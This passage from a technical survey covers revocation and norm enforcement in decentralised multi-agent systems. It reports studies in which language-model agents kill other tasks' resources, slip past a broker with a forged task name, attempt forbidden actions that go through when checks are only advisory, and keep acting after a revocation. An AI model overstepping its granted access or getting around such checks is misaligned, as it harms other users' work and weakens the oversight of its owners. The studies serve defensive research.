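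Groups that share data without a central server face this problem in practice. The largest example is Matrix, a system for group communication. Jacob and Hartenstein (2025), in *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief*, put its public network at more than 100 million users on more than 100,000 servers, and France, Germany and Sweden run private networks for their public sectors. Keyhive is a newer project for shared documents. Ink & Switch's *Welcome to the Keyhive* raises the case of a document with exactly two administrators who revoke each other, but defers the answer.

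Agents in such systems act first and reconcile their records afterwards, as in the relaxed ratification design. Jacob and Hartenstein compare this to a cash machine that pays out while offline, after which the bank checks for overdrafts. Matrix keeps a group's history as a graph of events joined by hash pointers. *Analysis of the Matrix Event Graph Replicated Data Type* (2020) describes how servers can only add to this graph.

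Matrix servers check each event twice. First, a server stores an event if the events before it in the graph authorize it. Both removals pass this check, since K and L were both keepers in the history that each had seen. Then, in a step Matrix calls state resolution, the server sorts all stored events into a single sequence that respects the happened-before order, with a fixed rule for ordering concurrent events. It goes through the sequence from the start and skips every event whose sender no longer has the necessary power. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types* (2023) explains that in a similar design, all honest copies reach the same result after a mutual revocation because they all store both removals and sort them in the same way.

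The servers may still revise their results as events arrive. A late event can fall anywhere in the sequence, and a late removal can cancel acts that had already taken effect. Suppose L has appointed a new keeper, M, and K's concurrent removal of L arrives an hour later. If the removal comes before the appointment in the sequence, M was never a keeper, although it may have granted the disk to someone in the meantime.

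### Why the graph cannot show who struck first

When two administrators remove each other at the same time, the rule for concurrent events decides who stays, so a dishonest administrator will try to exploit it. Suppose L removes K. After receiving L's message, K signs a removal of L without a pointer to that message, so that the two removals look concurrent. This is called backdating.

A protocol can forbid an agent from issuing two concurrent acts, but this rule exposes K only if K had signed something after receiving its removal. Dougal also advises against expelling everyone who breaks such a rule, because honest users break it by accident when they restore an old backup.

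Dougal concludes that no rule based on the graph alone can be fair, because an honest duel and a revenge removal can produce exactly the same graph. A rule that upholds L's removal of K when it is revenge must also let L win the honest duel, where K has an equally good claim.

A system can avoid this conflict by making it impossible for two agents to remove each other. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) forbids revoking the components that perform revocations, partly because it is unclear which of two mutual revocations should take effect. In *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026), an agent can revoke only access that it granted and any access that others passed on from that grant. If K appointed L, K can remove L, but L can't remove K. Every chain of grants leads back to the agent that started the group, which nobody can remove. If somebody steals that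 agent's key, the others have to start a new group.

Under *Room Version 12*, the current rules for Matrix chat groups, a user can remove only someone with a strictly lower power level, so equals can't remove each other directly. Dougal shows, in a simplified model, how backdating gets around such a restriction. Suppose K appointed L as its equal. K then signs a resignation backdated to before the appointment. In the sorted sequence, K resigns first, so K had no power to appoint L, and L loses its position. Creators of Matrix groups now have an infinite power level that nobody can lower, so they can't resign and can't use this trick.

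### Seniority, strong removal and waiting

If the parties do want K and L to be able to remove each other, they need a rule for the duel.

In the keynote *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-First Access Control*, Kleppmann (2025) proposed ordering concurrent acts by seniority, so that the more senior agent's acts come first. The founder has rank 1, anyone the founder adds has rank 2, and so on, with hashes breaking ties.

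*Room Version 12* puts the act of the sender with the higher power level first. If the power levels are equal, the earlier timestamp usually decides, and if the timestamps are also equal, the act with the lower identifier goes first.

p2panda, a software library for decentralised groups, uses what it calls strong removal by default. When two managers remove each other concurrently, both removals take effect. Anything else the two did concurrently becomes void, as does everything that depended on it.

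Dougal's own proposal is an arbiter, a neutral agent that regularly signs a list of the latest events it has seen. Each list closes an epoch, and events in earlier epochs come first in the sequence, regardless of their pointers.

The table shows the result of each rule in an honest duel and in the case of revenge, assuming that K appointed L:

| Rule | K and L remove each other at the same time | L removes K, and K backdates a removal of L |
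|---|---|---|
| Seniority | K stays | K stays |
| Earlier timestamp | Whoever has the earlier timestamp stays | K stays if it writes in an earlier time |
| Strong removal | Both are out | Both are out |
| Arbiter | If both acts fall in one epoch, another rule decides | L stays if an epoch closed between the two acts |

Seniority treats the keepers unequally. L can't effectively remove K, because K can always cancel its removal by backdating, and so can a thief who has K's key. Seniority also fails to make K's own resignation stick, because K can resign and then backdate a removal of L. Both acts come from K, so seniority can't order them, and the tie is broken by data in the events, which K controls. Timestamps treat the keepers equally but favor whoever is more willing to lie about the time.

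Strong removal gives up availability. After two keepers remove each other at the same time, nobody can grant the disk, and a keeper willing to lose its own position can always remove the other. But a thief who has stolen either keeper's key can't use the mutual removal to keep that keeper's position.

When removals cancel concurrent acts, one removal can also restore a grant that another had voided, a side effect that Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein describe in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control*. Suppose L grants the disk to Q and K concurrently removes L, which voids the grant. A third keeper, M, has seen L's grant but not K's removal of L, and now removes K. M's removal of K is concurrent with K's removal of L and cancels it, so L's grant to Q becomes valid again. M acted after the grant and may not have intended to affect it.

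The keepers could instead wait until a majority agrees on the order of the removals, but two keepers who disagree can't form a majority. With more keepers, Dougal points out that a dishonest one can backdate the appointment of accounts it secretly controls, and so outvote the rest. This is less of a problem if the parties know that each key belongs to a different owner. Even then, a suspect keeper stays in office until enough keepers can be reached. In 213,490 Matrix groups with at least three privileged users, Dougal found that these users were mostly on a single server, so requiring a majority of servers would have added little reliability.

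An arbiter avoids the vote but brings back a trusted party, though one with a narrow role. The agents can keep working while it is offline, and only their recent acts can still be reversed. If it signs two conflicting epochs, anyone who has both can prove it, as with a double act. Deliberate delay is harder to prove, because an arbiter that holds back L's removal of K can blame the network. Dougal works for Element, which develops software based on Matrix. Matrix's defences against backdating were still under development when Dougal gave a 2026 conference talk on them, *Project Hydra (phase 2+3)*.

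For the disk, keeping a compromised keeper is worse than losing an honest one. A thief with K's key can remove L and give anyone access, while removing both keepers only leaves the disk idle. Strong removal therefore suits the disk if the agreement lets P, Q and the other parties appoint a new keeper without K or L. The parties could also make W, the agent that only checks acts, the arbiter. A keeper that L has removed would then have only until the end of the current epoch to remove L too.

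## What happens to work in progress when access is revoked?

As long as the disk has only one keeper, K, and nobody revokes access, K never records the disk as free while an agent still has it. But when K revokes agent P's access, K records the disk as free even though P may still be writing to it.

Suppose K has granted the disk to P, and P's check-out crosses with K's revocation:

| Time | What happens | K's record | P's record |
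|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K sends a revocation, and P sends a check-out | free | out with P |
| 6 | P's check-out reaches K, too late to count | free | out with P |
| 7 | K grants the disk to Q | granted to Q | out with P |
| 8 | Q receives the grant and starts writing | granted to Q | out with P |
| 12 | The revocation reaches P, which stops | out with Q | free |

From 8 to 12, both P and Q write to the disk. If the network loses the revocation, P doesn't stop at all.

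### What a norm can and cannot settle

Changing the wording of the rule doesn't solve this. If a revocation takes effect when K sends it, P breaks the rule from time 5 and has no way of knowing. If it takes effect when P receives it, P is within its rights until 12, but K can't tell when P has received it. Singh's rule that an owner may withdraw an instrument only while nobody is using it doesn't help either, because at time 5 K has no sign that anybody is using the disk.

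No other wording of the rule would do better. P might receive the revocation and stop, or the message might get lost and P might carry on. If P sends nothing further, K has the same record in both cases, so any rule K applies to that record gives the same answer. If the rule lets K grant the disk to Q, P and Q collide in the case where the message got lost. If it doesn't, the disk stays idle in the case where P has stopped.

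A norm can still determine who is liable for the damage. For example, the parties can agree that P is not at fault for anything it writes before it receives the revocation, and that K must compensate Q because K chose to grant the disk again. This gives K a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect Q's files.

The norm can also forbid K from making a new grant until P has signed a message confirming that it has stopped. This protects the files if P is honest, but K can no longer reassign the disk without P's cooperation, so P keeps the disk if it stays silent or crashes.

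Or the parties can use a lease, under which P agrees in advance to stop at a stated time unless K renews the grant. This lets K make a new grant after that time without hearing from P.

### Leases and the 62 seconds

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of a server's files. A lease is the server's promise not to change a file for a set time, say ten seconds, without the computer's approval. To change the file sooner, the server asks every computer with a lease on it for approval. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until that computer's lease runs out.

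Suppose K gives P a 60-second lease at 12:00:00, and their clocks differ by at most two seconds. P stops when its own clock reads 12:01:00. If P's clock is two seconds behind K's, K's clock then reads 12:01:02. K must therefore wait 62 seconds by its own clock before it grants the disk to Q.

Gray and Cheriton put the allowance on the other side, so that the holder stops early and the server doesn't wait longer. The time the holder can actually use is then:

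```
usable time = lease term - time for the grant to arrive - clock allowance
```

If the grant takes a second to arrive, P has 60 − 1 − 2 = 57 seconds. A three-second lease would give P no usable time and still make Q wait, so Gray and Cheriton point out that granting no lease is better than granting a very short one.

If K's clock runs fast or P's runs slow, K may grant the disk to Q while P is still writing. The opposite errors only waste time. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day if K states the lease as a duration and there is a known limit on how far the clocks drift apart.

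The 62 seconds guarantee that P sends no more writes, but its last write may still be in the network and arrive after Q has started. K can prevent this by numbering its grants. Every write carries the number of the grant it relies on, and the disk server rejects any write whose number is lower than the latest.

### When the holder is cut off

If P crashes five seconds into its lease, the disk stays idle for another 57 seconds while Q waits. If P is working normally but loses its connection to K, it can't renew the lease and has to stop when the lease ends, perhaps halfway through a file, even if nobody else wants the disk. A two-hour copying job needs about 120 renewals of a one-minute lease, and a single outage longer than the time left on the lease interrupts the job.

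With a longer lease, the holder can keep access through a longer outage, but Q must wait longer after a crash. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what it was without leases, and the total load on the server was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. These figures are for files that computers read often and rarely change. For the disk, the right length depends on how long Q can wait and how often connections fail.

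Leases also help when K crashes. K needs to store only the longest term it has ever granted. After a restart it waits that long, and then every old lease has expired.

This assumes that P stops when its lease runs out. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to handle crashes and lost messages, not computers that misbehave, and P has a different owner and can set its clock back. When agents are independent, the server therefore needs to refuse writes that arrive after the lease expires, or the system needs at least to penalize them.

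### LeaseGuard

An agent can also lose a resource without anybody revoking its access. Agents built on language models often have broad rights on a shared computer, and one that needs a port or a file may kill the program using it. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to run a command does not include permission to take a resource from its current holder.

In their system, every protected resource has a lease record. It contains the resource's identity, the task and owner that hold it, an expiry time, a test of whether the holder is still working, and a rule about sharing. A program called the broker checks each action before it runs:

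1. It works out which resource the action really affects, so that an agent can't get around a lease by using another name for the same file.
2. It looks up the lease and tests whether the holder is still working.
3. It judges whether the action would be harmless to the holder, slow it down, or destroy its work.
4. It lets the action through, limits it, proposes an alternative such as a temporary folder, or tells the agent to wait.

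An agent can destroy a working holder's resource only with an override, a signed permission for one task, one operation and one resource.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 60 conflicts, such as two tasks that need the same lock, with two small language models. Averaged over both models, the results were:

| Protection | Holder displaced | New task completed | Completed without harm to the holder |
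|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to spare the holder | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Lock that admits one action at a time | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The lock made no difference because it determines only the order of actions, so a destructive action does the same damage after waiting for the lock. Most of LeaseGuard's successes came from the alternatives it offered. In 81 of the 120 conflict runs the model got a second choice, and it completed the task in 73 of those. The models were very small and chose from a fixed set of actions, so the figures are weak evidence of how a stronger agent with a free choice of commands would behave.

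Zhu and colleagues state three requirements for LeaseGuard. One is that every action must go through the broker, since an agent with direct access to the command line can ignore it. Another is that the broker must know for certain who is asking. The first version accepted anyone who gave the holder's task name, so a forged name was enough to displace the holder. The second version also checks the owner, and it refused the same attempt.

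The third requirement is reliable renewal. When a healthy holder missed a renewal, both versions let another task displace it. In Gray and Cheriton's scheme, this does no harm because the holder stops using the file when its lease expires. In LeaseGuard, the holder loses its protection at expiry but keeps working. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing the holder's health before giving its resource away. That works on a single computer, but K can't test the health of a P on the other side of a broken connection.

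### Grants that travel

K can also grant access by giving P a signed token, called a capability, which P shows to the disk server each time it writes. An agent keeps its own capabilities, which name what it may use, whereas an access list of permitted agents stays with the resource.

More than one agent at a time can have the power to request the disk. Suppose K gives P this power in a token and allows P to pass it on. P signs a token for another agent, R, and attaches K's token. R does the same for an agent S. When S makes a request, K's server checks the chain of signatures from K to P to R to S.

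*A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control* (Chander, Mitchell and Dean, 2001) describes such chains of delegated rights as a transition system. Kissel's lecture slides, *Access Controls and Trust Management*, give the details. A state consists of two tables. One lists the agents that hold a right directly from the resource, and the other records who has passed which right to whom. Each entry has a number that limits how much further the right can be passed on. Six kinds of act change the tables: creating and deleting resources, adding agents to the direct list and removing them, and delegating and revoking rights.

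No table lists everyone who has access. An agent has access if it can prove it from the entries, and S's proof has three steps:

```
P is on the direct list for the disk
P passed the right to R
R passed the right to S
```

If K removes P from the direct list, the proofs for P, R and S all fail at the first step, so that one change ends access for all three. With an ordinary access list, an administrator would have to find out that R and S got their access through P, which the list doesn't record, and then delete the three names separately. This is why Chander and colleagues could prove that access lists can't in general reproduce the behaviour of delegation. The two approaches are equivalent if nobody may pass rights on.

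In the model, everyone sees the change at once. Revocation is harder with real tokens, because it doesn't change the signatures, so the chain that S carries looks as valid as before. The server has to compare every link with K's latest revocations, including links whose owners it has never dealt with. If it checks only the last link, from R to S, it will admit S. Chaudhuri (2008), in *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control*, examined a leading design for distributed storage with capabilities and found several subtle ways it could go wrong.

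Expiry times limit how long revoked access remains usable. If P's token lasts until 14:00, the agreement can require that no token based on it lasts longer. The whole chain then expires by 14:00, even if K's revocation reaches nobody.

### When an agent has access by two routes

Suppose K gives both P and Q the power to request the disk, and both pass it to R, which passes it to S. K then revokes P's power. R still has a valid chain through Q, so R and S should keep their power.

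Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the right result for this case. Let G be the graph of all grants, e the grant that somebody revokes, and reach(G) the agents that can trace a chain back to an original source. The agents that should lose access are:

```
reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

These are the agents for which every chain went through e. In the example, P is the only one. A program that cuts off everything below P would also wrongly cut off R and S. A program that follows only the grants in K's own organisation would miss agents further down the chain that belong to somebody else.

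When two revocations happen at the same time, a program has to remove both grants before working out who still has power. Suppose R holds power through both P and Q, and K revokes P's power and Q's power together. Revoking either one alone leaves R with the chain through the other. If the program works out the two results separately and combines them, R keeps its power without any valid chain.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Their program produced a correct, checkable result in all 500 runs. In 320 cases, it kept a shared agent's access where a program that cuts off everything below the point of revocation would have removed it. Their definition covers only agreements in which one valid chain is enough to keep access. It doesn't cover agreements in which R needs approval from both P and Q, where losing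 either should end R's access.

### What K has to remember

The graph of grants contains information that a list of current permissions lacks. Suppose K grants a permission to P, and P grants it to R. In a second version, K also grants it to R directly. The list shows P and R as holders in both versions. But if K revokes P's permission, R loses its permission in the first version and keeps it in the second.

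Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out how much information a system must keep to get every such case right. Two histories can share a stored state only if every possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. With N agents besides the original source, and one right, the number of bits needed is:

| Rules | Bits needed | For 10 agents |
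|---|---|---|
| No revocation | About N | 10 |
| Revocation, with any number of grants to each agent | On the order of N² | Up to about 100 |
| Revocation, with at most one grant to each agent | On the order of N log N | Fewer |

The proof uses a chain in which K grants access to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on up to agent N. Anyone in the chain can also grant access directly to an agent further along. Such a shortcut has no immediate effect, because the later agent already has access. It matters only if somebody revokes all the other grants to that agent. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each may or may not exist, so the system has to store a separate bit for each. With ten agents that is 45 bits, and none of them can be worked out from a complete list of who can trace a chain to whom.

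If each agent may have only one grant, K has to record only where that grant came from. But then R can't have a backup chain through Q, so it loses access whenever P does.

Choi and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of revocation. Under persistent revocation, only the revoked grant disappears, and P's grant to R remains on record without effect. If K restores P's power a month later, R's power comes back too. Under cascading revocation, P's grant to R disappears as well, and P would have to make it again. The tables in Chander and colleagues' model follow the persistent rule. For the disk, cascading revocation seems safer, because after a month everyone may have forgotten that R was involved.

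A database can easily store a million bits for a thousand agents, but agents built on language models often work from short summaries, which may leave out the grant that matters. To test this, Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same present permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. A model solved a pair only if it got both cases right. Four models that worked from a 256-token extract of the history solved 2 of 64 pairs. When the researchers also gave them a trusted answer from the record, they solved 63. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs from the full history. It could solve none from the extracts, because the two extracts in each pair were identical.

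In another test, the models kept their own notes as events came in, although the complete record would always have fitted into the space they had. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs from its notes and 94 from the exact record, and Gemma solved 61 and 88. It therefore makes sense for K to keep its grants in an ordinary database and let a program look up the answer, even if K itself runs on a language model. A last test supports this. Qwen attempted eight forbidden actions in each of two sets of runs. All eight took effect when the check against the record was only advice, and none did when it was binding.

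### Has the revocation arrived everywhere?

K's record may be right while K's servers are out of date. Suppose the disk server consists of several machines, or gateways, and each keeps its own copy of the current permissions to save time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation in such a system into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
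2. It puts a signed message in the queue for sending.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period of observation.

The experiment ran on sixteen rented cloud machines with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A deliberate network fault stopped one receiver from passing revocations on to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the issuer got no sign of the fault. Of the 225 calls, 112 went to that receiver's gateways, which let them all through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines.

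The 49.78% share is only a result of the set-up, in which about half the calls went through the cut-off gateways, and doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice. The experiment does establish that an acknowledgement is no evidence that access has ended. A further test used an agent that chose its own next steps. When all gateways had the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the fault held the revocation back, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and 145 changes to files and databases took effect.

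Leases help here too. If every gateway must renew its copy of the permissions each minute and refuse everyone when it can't, a gateway that is cut off soon stops admitting P, but it also stops admitting agents that still have access.

### Work that P has already handed on

P may have started work that can continue without it. Suppose P has scheduled K's server to overwrite some files at 02:00 and given R a job that will write its results to the disk. K revokes P's access at 23:00 and P's owner shuts P down, but the server still overwrites the files at 02:00.

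Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that the usual ways to stop an agent don't guarantee that work in progress will end. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and A2A both let one party ask another to cancel a task. A positive reply means that the other party has received the request or tried to act on it, not that the work has stopped. Revoking P's token doesn't stop the job if the server checks the token only when it accepts the job.

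Their goal is quiescence. A system is quiescent with respect to a revoked grant if no server will accept anything further under that grant, and there is a receipt for everything that a server accepted shortly before. Other work can go on. For the disk, their protocol would work like this:

1. **The cut.** K permanently records that P's grant number 7 has ended, and from then on nobody can pass on or extend rights under it. K also fixes a list of all servers that the grant could affect and all messages already on their way between them.
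2. **The search.** K looks for everything that depends on grant 7, including tokens, scheduled jobs, queued messages and tasks at other agents.
3. **The fence.** Each server installs a barrier and then refuses every action under grant 7, including the 02:00 job.
4. **The accounts.** Each server reports what it accepted before its barrier and what became of each message on K's list. The receiving server must have accepted it, refused it, or let it expire.
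5. **The verdict.** A separate program checks the reports and decides whether the system is quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

K can't make all servers install their barriers at the same moment, so a write may reach a server after the cut but before that server has installed its barrier. That write counts, and the server issues a receipt for it. P's writes still race with the revocation, but each server can now determine the outcome from its own log.

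The accounts are necessary because two servers can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message from one to the other is still on its way. The verdict is indeterminate whenever evidence is missing, and waiting never changes it to success. If an outside service can't be inspected or blocked, K can't tell whether it has a hidden job. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can always give the right answer in that case.

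If R also has its power through Q, its job may continue after P revokes its grant, but only if the server explicitly switches the job to the authorization through Q. To do this, the server rechecks the chain through Q, replaces the old authorization in a single step, and makes sure that the job itself hasn't changed. Without this switch, R could carry on under P's revoked grant simply because it has another one.

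Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never declares a system quiescent when it isn't, under nine assumptions. The most demanding are that K's list of servers is complete and that every server enforces its barrier. They also ran 17 test cases with a separate program that tried to carry out a job after it was cancelled. The late job took effect in both cases that used only a cancellation and in the one case that used a cut without a fence. With both a cut and a fence, the server refused the job, even after a restart. The tests ran on a local system without outside services, so they confirm the logic but don't measure how many real services could supply the reports.

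Quiescence doesn't repair partial work. If P had written 40 of 100 files when the barrier went up, those 40 stay, and P can't clean them up because it no longer has write access. The agreement needs a rule for this. K could grant P a short lease just for cleanup, if it still trusts P enough. To cover cases where it doesn't, the agreement should have P write to a temporary copy from the start, and the server should replace the original files only when P returns the disk. Revocation then leaves the original files unchanged, and K can delete the copy.

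## Who makes the norms hold?

A revocation protects the disk only if the server refuses P's writes. Every rule so far has likewise needed either a program that blocks an act or an agent that notices a breach and responds. Without a central authority, the parties have to choose whom to trust with this work.

| Arrangement | Who acts | When | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at the resource | The server that handles the disk | Before the act takes effect | The server and whoever runs it |
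| Controller beside each agent | A program that passes on the agent's messages | Before the message leaves | That every controller applies the same rules |
| Monitor | An agent that collects reports of events | Usually after the act | The observers, the monitor and whoever punishes |
| The agents themselves | P, Q and the others, who check or report each other | Before or after the act | That enough agents check and that their reports are true |

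### A gate at the resource

K's disk server is a gate. It checks each write for a valid signature, a current grant and an unexpired lease, and drops the write if any of the three is missing. This works regardless of how P is built or what P's owner intends, and it blocks the write before any damage occurs.

But a gate controls only what passes through it, and it doesn't restrain K, who runs it. W, the agent that only checks acts, could run the server instead, but the parties would then have to trust W.

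A gate also needs every fact the rule depends on. For one disk, that is a few variables. Suppose instead that thousands of agents query a database that runs on many machines, and the parties want to limit each agent's queries. A single gate would have to track every agent's allowance and handle every query. It would slow down under load, and a crash would cut off every agent.

### A controller beside every agent

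In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu move the check to the sender. Each agent has a controller, a program that sits between the agent and the network. All controllers in a group carry the same rules, called the law. When P sends a message to Q, P's controller applies the law and may forward the message to Q's controller, which applies the law again before delivering it.

The law covers four main kinds of event:

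- **Sent:** an agent's message reaches its own controller.
- **Arrived:** a message reaches the recipient's controller.
- **Obligation due:** a time limit that the controller set earlier has run out.
- **Exception:** an operation has failed, for example because the recipient doesn't respond.

For each event, the controller computes a ruling, which is a list of operations such as forwarding the message or changing the agent's control state. The control state is the controller's record about its agent, such as the agent's role or remaining budget, and the agent can't edit it. If the ruling is empty, the event has no effect.

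A ruling depends only on the event and the control state of the agent where the event occurs, and it can order operations only at that agent's controller. P's controller therefore never has to look anything up about Q, and the group needs no central server for its messages. In the version that Minsky and Ungureanu describe in detail, a "secretary" admits members and hands out the law, but it does not handle their messages afterwards.

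Their main example is a law for the database. An agent with the role of regulator hands out budgets, and each query costs one unit. In simplified form:

| Event | Condition | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends "give v units" | The agent is the regulator | Forward the message |
| An agent sends "move v units" | Its budget is at least v | Subtract v, and forward the message as "give v units" |
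| "Give v units" arrives | None | Add v to the recipient's budget, and deliver the message |
| An agent sends a query | Its budget is above zero | Subtract 1, and forward the query |
| A query arrives | None | Deliver it |

Here is one run, in which P and Q are clients of the database and start with nothing:

| Act | P's budget | Q's budget |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator gives P 3 units | 3 | 0 |
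| P moves 2 units to Q | 1 | 2 |
| P sends a query | 0 | 2 |
| P sends another query, which its controller drops | 0 | 2 |
| Q sends P "give 5 units", which Q's controller drops | 0 | 2 |

The two units leave P's control state before they enter Q's, so nobody can spend them twice. Q's message in the last row fails because no rule lets an ordinary agent send it.

An extended version takes back unused budgets. When an agent receives units, its controller sets an obligation that comes due in ten seconds. A query cancels the obligation and starts a new one. If an obligation comes due, the controller sends the agent's whole budget to the regulator. The agent can't neglect this kind of obligation, because the controller carries it out.

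Even perfect enforcement doesn't close the loophole in this law. Suppose P receives a unit at second 0 and moves it to Q at second 9. At second 10 P's obligation comes due, but P has nothing to return. Q's obligation comes due at second 19, so Q moves the unit back at second 18. The two can keep an unused unit forever this way, because each move gives the recipient another ten seconds.

A similar law could govern the disk. Access would be a single token in one agent's control state. K's grant moves the token to P's controller, and a controller forwards a write only if its agent has the token. K can't make a second grant because it no longer has the token. When the lease ends, P's controller sends the token back, whether or not P agrees.

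Lost messages are more dangerous with a token than with a budget. Minsky and Ungureanu add a rule that restores the sender's units if the recipient's controller can't be reached. If the message did arrive and only the confirmation was lost, the same rule would leave both K and P with a token. With a budget, this error allows an extra database query, which does little harm, but two holders of the disk can destroy each other's files.

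Nobody has to join such a group, but if the disk server accepts only messages that come through a controller under the agreed law, an agent that wants the disk must accept that law. Each controller attaches a hash of its law to every message, and the receiving controller rejects the message unless the hash matches that of its own law. This check detects a controller with a different law, but not one that P has altered to send the right hash and ignore the law. Minsky and Ungureanu mainly address accidental violations. To guard against deliberate ones, they require certified controllers that sign their messages, preferably on machines that the agents don't run.

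That protection slows messages. If a message takes about 100 milliseconds between distant networks and a controller needs 1 millisecond per event, enforcing the law adds about 2% to the delivery time when each controller runs on its own agent's machine. The prototype needed 3.5 milliseconds per event, which would raise this to about 7%. A central coordinator adds about 100%, because every message makes two long trips. If the controllers run on distant trusted machines, a message makes three long trips and the law adds 200%. Decentralised control then delivers each message more slowly than a central coordinator, but it still spreads the load and has no single point of failure.

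### Monitors that watch and report

A controller deals only with messages, so if P has to encrypt its copies of Q's files or repair something, somebody else has to find out whether it did. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, by Modgil, Oren and colleagues, divides this work among three roles. Observers report what happened, a monitor works out which norms agents have violated, and a manager imposes the sanctions.

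The choice of observer matters most. In one example from Modgil and colleagues, a company's finance department has to pay a supplier. If only the supplier's word counts as proof of payment, the supplier can keep quiet about a payment and get the department punished. If the department's own message counts, it can falsely claim to have paid and escape punishment. Modgil and colleagues therefore want the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as fulfilment and on an observer they all trust to report it, such as the bank. For the return of the disk, the observer could be W, reading the server's log.

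The monitor represents each norm as a small transition network with five states. If P checks the disk out at time 5 and must return it before time 29, the network looks like this:

| State | When P's duty is in it |
|---|---|
| Abstract | P has not checked the disk out |
| Activated | P checks the disk out at 5 |
| Not violated | P has returned the disk, or it is not yet 29 |
| Violated | It is 29, and P has not returned the disk |
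| Expired | P has returned the disk, or it is 29 |

If P hasn't returned the disk at 29, the conditions for "violated" and "expired" are both true. The monitor must test for the violation first, because a duty that goes straight from "not violated" to "expired" counts as fulfilled. The printed algorithm has an error here. After moving a norm to "violated", it goes on to test for expiry in the same pass, so the monitor would report only the expiry to the manager. The prototype, however, reported both.

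Modgil and colleagues tested the prototype on a contract for aircraft engines, in which a repair site had seven days for a repair and could not buy parts from a certain manufacturer. They ran four scenarios (a repair on time, a late repair, a forbidden purchase and a permitted one), and the monitor reported each as they expected. The tests show that the design can run, but they used an honest observer and a tiny load. The prototype also assumes that an event has not happened until the observer reports it, so it could not distinguish a lost report of P's return from a late return. Observers and monitors can themselves be bound by norms and monitored, which makes collusion harder, but the parties still have to trust somebody at the end of the chain.

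One monitor may not see enough to detect a violation. Suppose P may publish Q's files only after Q has agreed. A monitor on P's network can see the publication and a monitor beside Q can see the agreement, but neither can tell alone whether P broke the rule. In *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, Testerink (2017) studies monitors that each observe part of the system and exchange information with others. The thesis uses roads that give instructions to self-driving cars as its example. The data includes every car's location, which is one reason not to collect it all in one place.

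Testerink proves that the proposed monitors detect every violation that can in principle be detected while the system runs, and that they report no false ones. This excludes obligations without a deadline, such as the chair's duty to assign the floor, because no monitor can ever report a violation of them. A similar result covers enforcement, where the difficulty is that several controllers may try to change the agents' behaviour in incompatible ways at the same time.

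### Paying the agents to check

Monitoring takes effort, and each agent would rather leave it to the others. Fines could pay for it, but an agent can avoid a fine by leaving and returning under a new name. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) pays for monitoring with tokens instead.

In one example, agents post content on a website, and the norm forbids abusive posts and stolen pictures. Posting costs one token. Agents with few tokens volunteer to check the post before it appears, and the system picks one of them at random. If the checker finds a violation, the post is removed and the checker earns tokens. If one post in five is bad, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average. The reward comes from another agent chosen at random, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. The total matters because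 nobody would bother to check if there were too many tokens, and nobody could post if there were too few. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and rejoining.

Alechina and colleagues prove that this arrangement can catch every bad post if agents break the norm only by accident. The proof assumes that there are many agents and that they care enough about future gains. Under these conditions, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently.

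Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the norm on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, so checkers would never earn a reward and would stop checking. Agents could then gain from bad posts again.

The best the system can do is to keep violations rare. Let a good post be worth 1 to its author and a bad one κ, which is more than 1. If the system checks posts with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. The designer picks a tolerable share of bad posts, β\*, and the system adjusts the checks to the share it has found, β:

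```
probability of a check = 1 - β* / (β κ)
```

Suppose κ is 2 and the designer tolerates 1% bad posts. When 1% of posts are bad, the system checks half of all posts. If the share rises to 2%, it checks 75%, and bad posts no longer benefit the agents that make them. If the share falls to 0.5%, the system stops checking, and bad posts become beneficial to those agents again.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the tokens spread out roughly as the theory predicts within about five rounds per agent and stayed that way for a million rounds. The simulated agents followed the prescribed strategy, so the results confirm that the token supply is stable, but not that real agents would follow the strategy. The scheme is also vulnerable to sabotage. In the basic version, the agents keep the accounts together and stop if they disagree, so a single agent that lies about a balance can halt everything.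 Three agents sharing a disk are also far too few for this scheme.

### Reports from rivals

In that scheme, a checker can easily prove a violation. When proving one takes judgement, an agent can falsely accuse a competitor. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents competed and could report each other. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing more.

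| Environment | What the agents compete for | Source of the norms | Agents per run |
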